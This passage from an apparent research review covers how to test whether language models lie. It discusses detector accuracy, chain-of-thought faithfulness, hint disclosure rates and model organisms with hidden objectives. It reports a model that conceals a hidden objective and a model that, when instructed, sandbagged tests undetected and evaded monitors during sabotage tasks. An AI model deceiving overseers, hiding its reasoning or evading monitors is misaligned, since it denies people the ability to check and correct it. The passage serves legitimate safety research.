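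The detector that read the chain of thought did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular. They had discarded responses whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning could expect to find the lies that remained. The problem is also more general, because researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that at least one method can reveal, and these may be easier to detect than other lies.

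Unreliable labels cause problems even without special training. Cooney and colleagues had a model check an existing set of answers that supposedly included lies by Llama 3.3 70B about hazardous science. The checking model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the answers labelled honest. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives a different one may be sincere and right. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, changed about a quarter of their own labels when a second model reviewed them with fuller information.

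Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking a model without this training. Training on one sort of feigned incapacity helped the models detect another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The detectors had probably learned what each setting looked like. Some of the supposed lies may also have been reflexes or changed beliefs, in which case the examples had no common feature for a detector to find.

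These results make the detectors poor evidence for strong claims about a particular belief. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to be at least 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They think no current method comes close to supporting such a claim, though a detector could still help identify answers to investigate further.

### When a model explains its own answer

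A tester can check "Canberra is the capital of Australia" without knowing why a model said it. But if the model adds "I chose Canberra because parliament meets there," she has to examine how it produced the answer to check whether that explanation is accurate. To check whether the explanation is honest, she also needs to know what the model believed about the cause.

In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, examples in the prompt marked every correct answer with a star. The next question, about how best to record data on fish populations, had a star beside the wrong answer, "a graph". The model chose the graph and explained that graphs suit quantitative comparisons. Hopkins and colleagues labelled such explanations as lies, but they also suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the star's influence. If so, the model is confabulating, which means it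 sincerely offers a plausible reason that wasn't the real one. They haven't tested this directly.

Researchers have used similar hints to measure how often models disclose an influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) marked the answers with a black square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the square in 3% of the cases where it should have, compared with 17% for a Qwen reasoning model, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini. Claude did best among the models without special training in reasoning, so that training seems to help, but even the reasoning models usually didn't mention the square.

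These rates may not carry over to other hints and questions. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact, and isn't a fixed property of a model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. For example, a remark that a professor favours Canberra might lead a model to consider Canberra, but its reasoning about parliament might then settle the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. To find out what the written reasoning contributes, researchers have to change it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a serious mistake in the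 reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer may not depend on that reasoning.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers create a known cause by inserting a fragment into the model's reasoning. The fragment tells the model to avoid naming Einstein, for instance because pseudo-scientific groups have used his name. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions this influence. As the title indicates, it tends not to. If the model can still read the fragment when it explains its answer, lack of access can't account for the omission. But the model may leave the fragment out because it doesn't treat the inserted words as its own reason.

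Shkolnikov's guessing game gives some evidence that models can report a reason already in the text. When the prompt had supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, the models later gave that reason. When the choice had instead come from sampling, with no earlier reason to report, they produced a reason to fit it, and their explanations looked much the same.

Asking a model about its own goals raises the same problem. Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, a common basis for model organisms, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about its training and goals, for example by agreeing that it had a hidden objective. When asked about four behaviours that it hadn't been trained to show, such as making up citations, it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Another version of Llama did have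 a hidden objective, to exploit biases in the scoring of its answers. It answered "yes" when asked if it had a hidden objective but "no" when asked if it had a secret objective.

A denial from such a model is not good evidence of a lie, because the training may have changed how the model answers without giving it any belief about what it was trained to do. To show that the model lied, a tester would have to show that it had a belief about its objective, not just that it had the objective. Hopkins and colleagues also found that models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at answering "Did you lie?". A model judging a transcript can compare the text with the facts without access to its own past computation.

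Most methods that examine an explanation's cause still rely on the chain of thought, which may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its reasoning is less able to detect relevant behaviour, such as misconduct. Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which describes the decrease as "substantial".

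When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results make the absence of a lie from Astra's chain of thought weaker evidence of honesty than it would be for Sol, but they don't show that Astra often conceals things in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 against using chains of thought as the final standard for labelling deception, because any lie that a model didn't write out in its reasoning would be labelled honest.

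### Objections to examining causes

The cause of an answer is hard to establish. Shkolnikov needed the models' word probabilities, and probes need activations, but outsiders usually can't get either for commercial models. Retraining a model to see what a particular part of its training contributed costs far more than either method. A model's lies may also have no single cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because it searches through possible moves, though no part of it represents that attack. If a model's lies came about in a similar way, a probe might find nothing they had in common.

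Some causal tests, however, need few runs. A tester can tell a model in one prompt that Amy knows about the tip and in another that she doesn't, then count the denials in each case. If the true denial rate rose from 30% to 63% when Amy didn't know, about 32 runs of each prompt would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it rose from 30% to 31%, the tester would need about 33,000 runs of each for the same chance. The objection that causal tests take too much work is therefore weaker against testing for large effects on production history than against testing for small effects or reconstructing training history.

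A different objection is that a false answer can do the same harm whatever the model believes. Shkolnikov acknowledges that old poker computers cost gamblers money without having any intentions, and Smith and colleagues think that developers can often reduce flattery by measuring it and adjusting the training. Cooney and colleagues add that a model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it, so even complete honesty wouldn't reveal the goal. These are good reasons to test for harmful behaviour directly, but preventing more false answers usually requires knowing why the model gave the earlier ones.

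| Why a model might say "Sydney" | Is it lying? | What would show this | What a developer might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned the wrong capital | No | Both histories: a source of the error, and signs that the model used what it had learned | The training data |
| Sampling picked a less probable word | No | Production history: the probabilities before sampling | The sampling rule |
| A forged notice in the prompt convinced it | No | Production history: what the model believed after reading the notice | How the model weighs documents |
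| Training taught it to say "Sydney" after a certain phrase | Only if it believes otherwise when it says so | Both histories: the training examples, and what the model believed in that run | The training examples |
| It believed "Canberra" and wanted to mislead the user | Yes | Production history: its belief, and whether the user's ignorance affected the answer | What the training rewards |

Knowing the cause also helps predict what a model will do elsewhere. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a single dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal makes further harm more likely. Similarly, a model that answers "Sydney" because it learned the wrong city should give the same answer even when the user already knows the right one, but it may not do so if the purpose of the answer is to mislead.

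The last objection, that a belief with a poor origin can still be sincere, is right, and it limits what training history can show about honesty. The model organism trained to think that every user is a woman has no evidence about any particular user. If it told a man "You are a woman", it would be honest, although its belief would be false and unwarranted. When it denies having any information about his gender, the denial is true in one sense, because the model's belief doesn't depend on anything about him. But the denial is still dishonest, because the model reasons that it knows his gender and then says that it doesn't.

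A model's training history is evidence of what it believes. On historical theories of content, it also helps determine what the model's states are about. A tester who knows that developers trained a model to assume that its users are women has a reason to doubt the model if it denies making that assumption, even before she looks at any activations. She still needs to check that the training worked and that the model had the belief when it answered.
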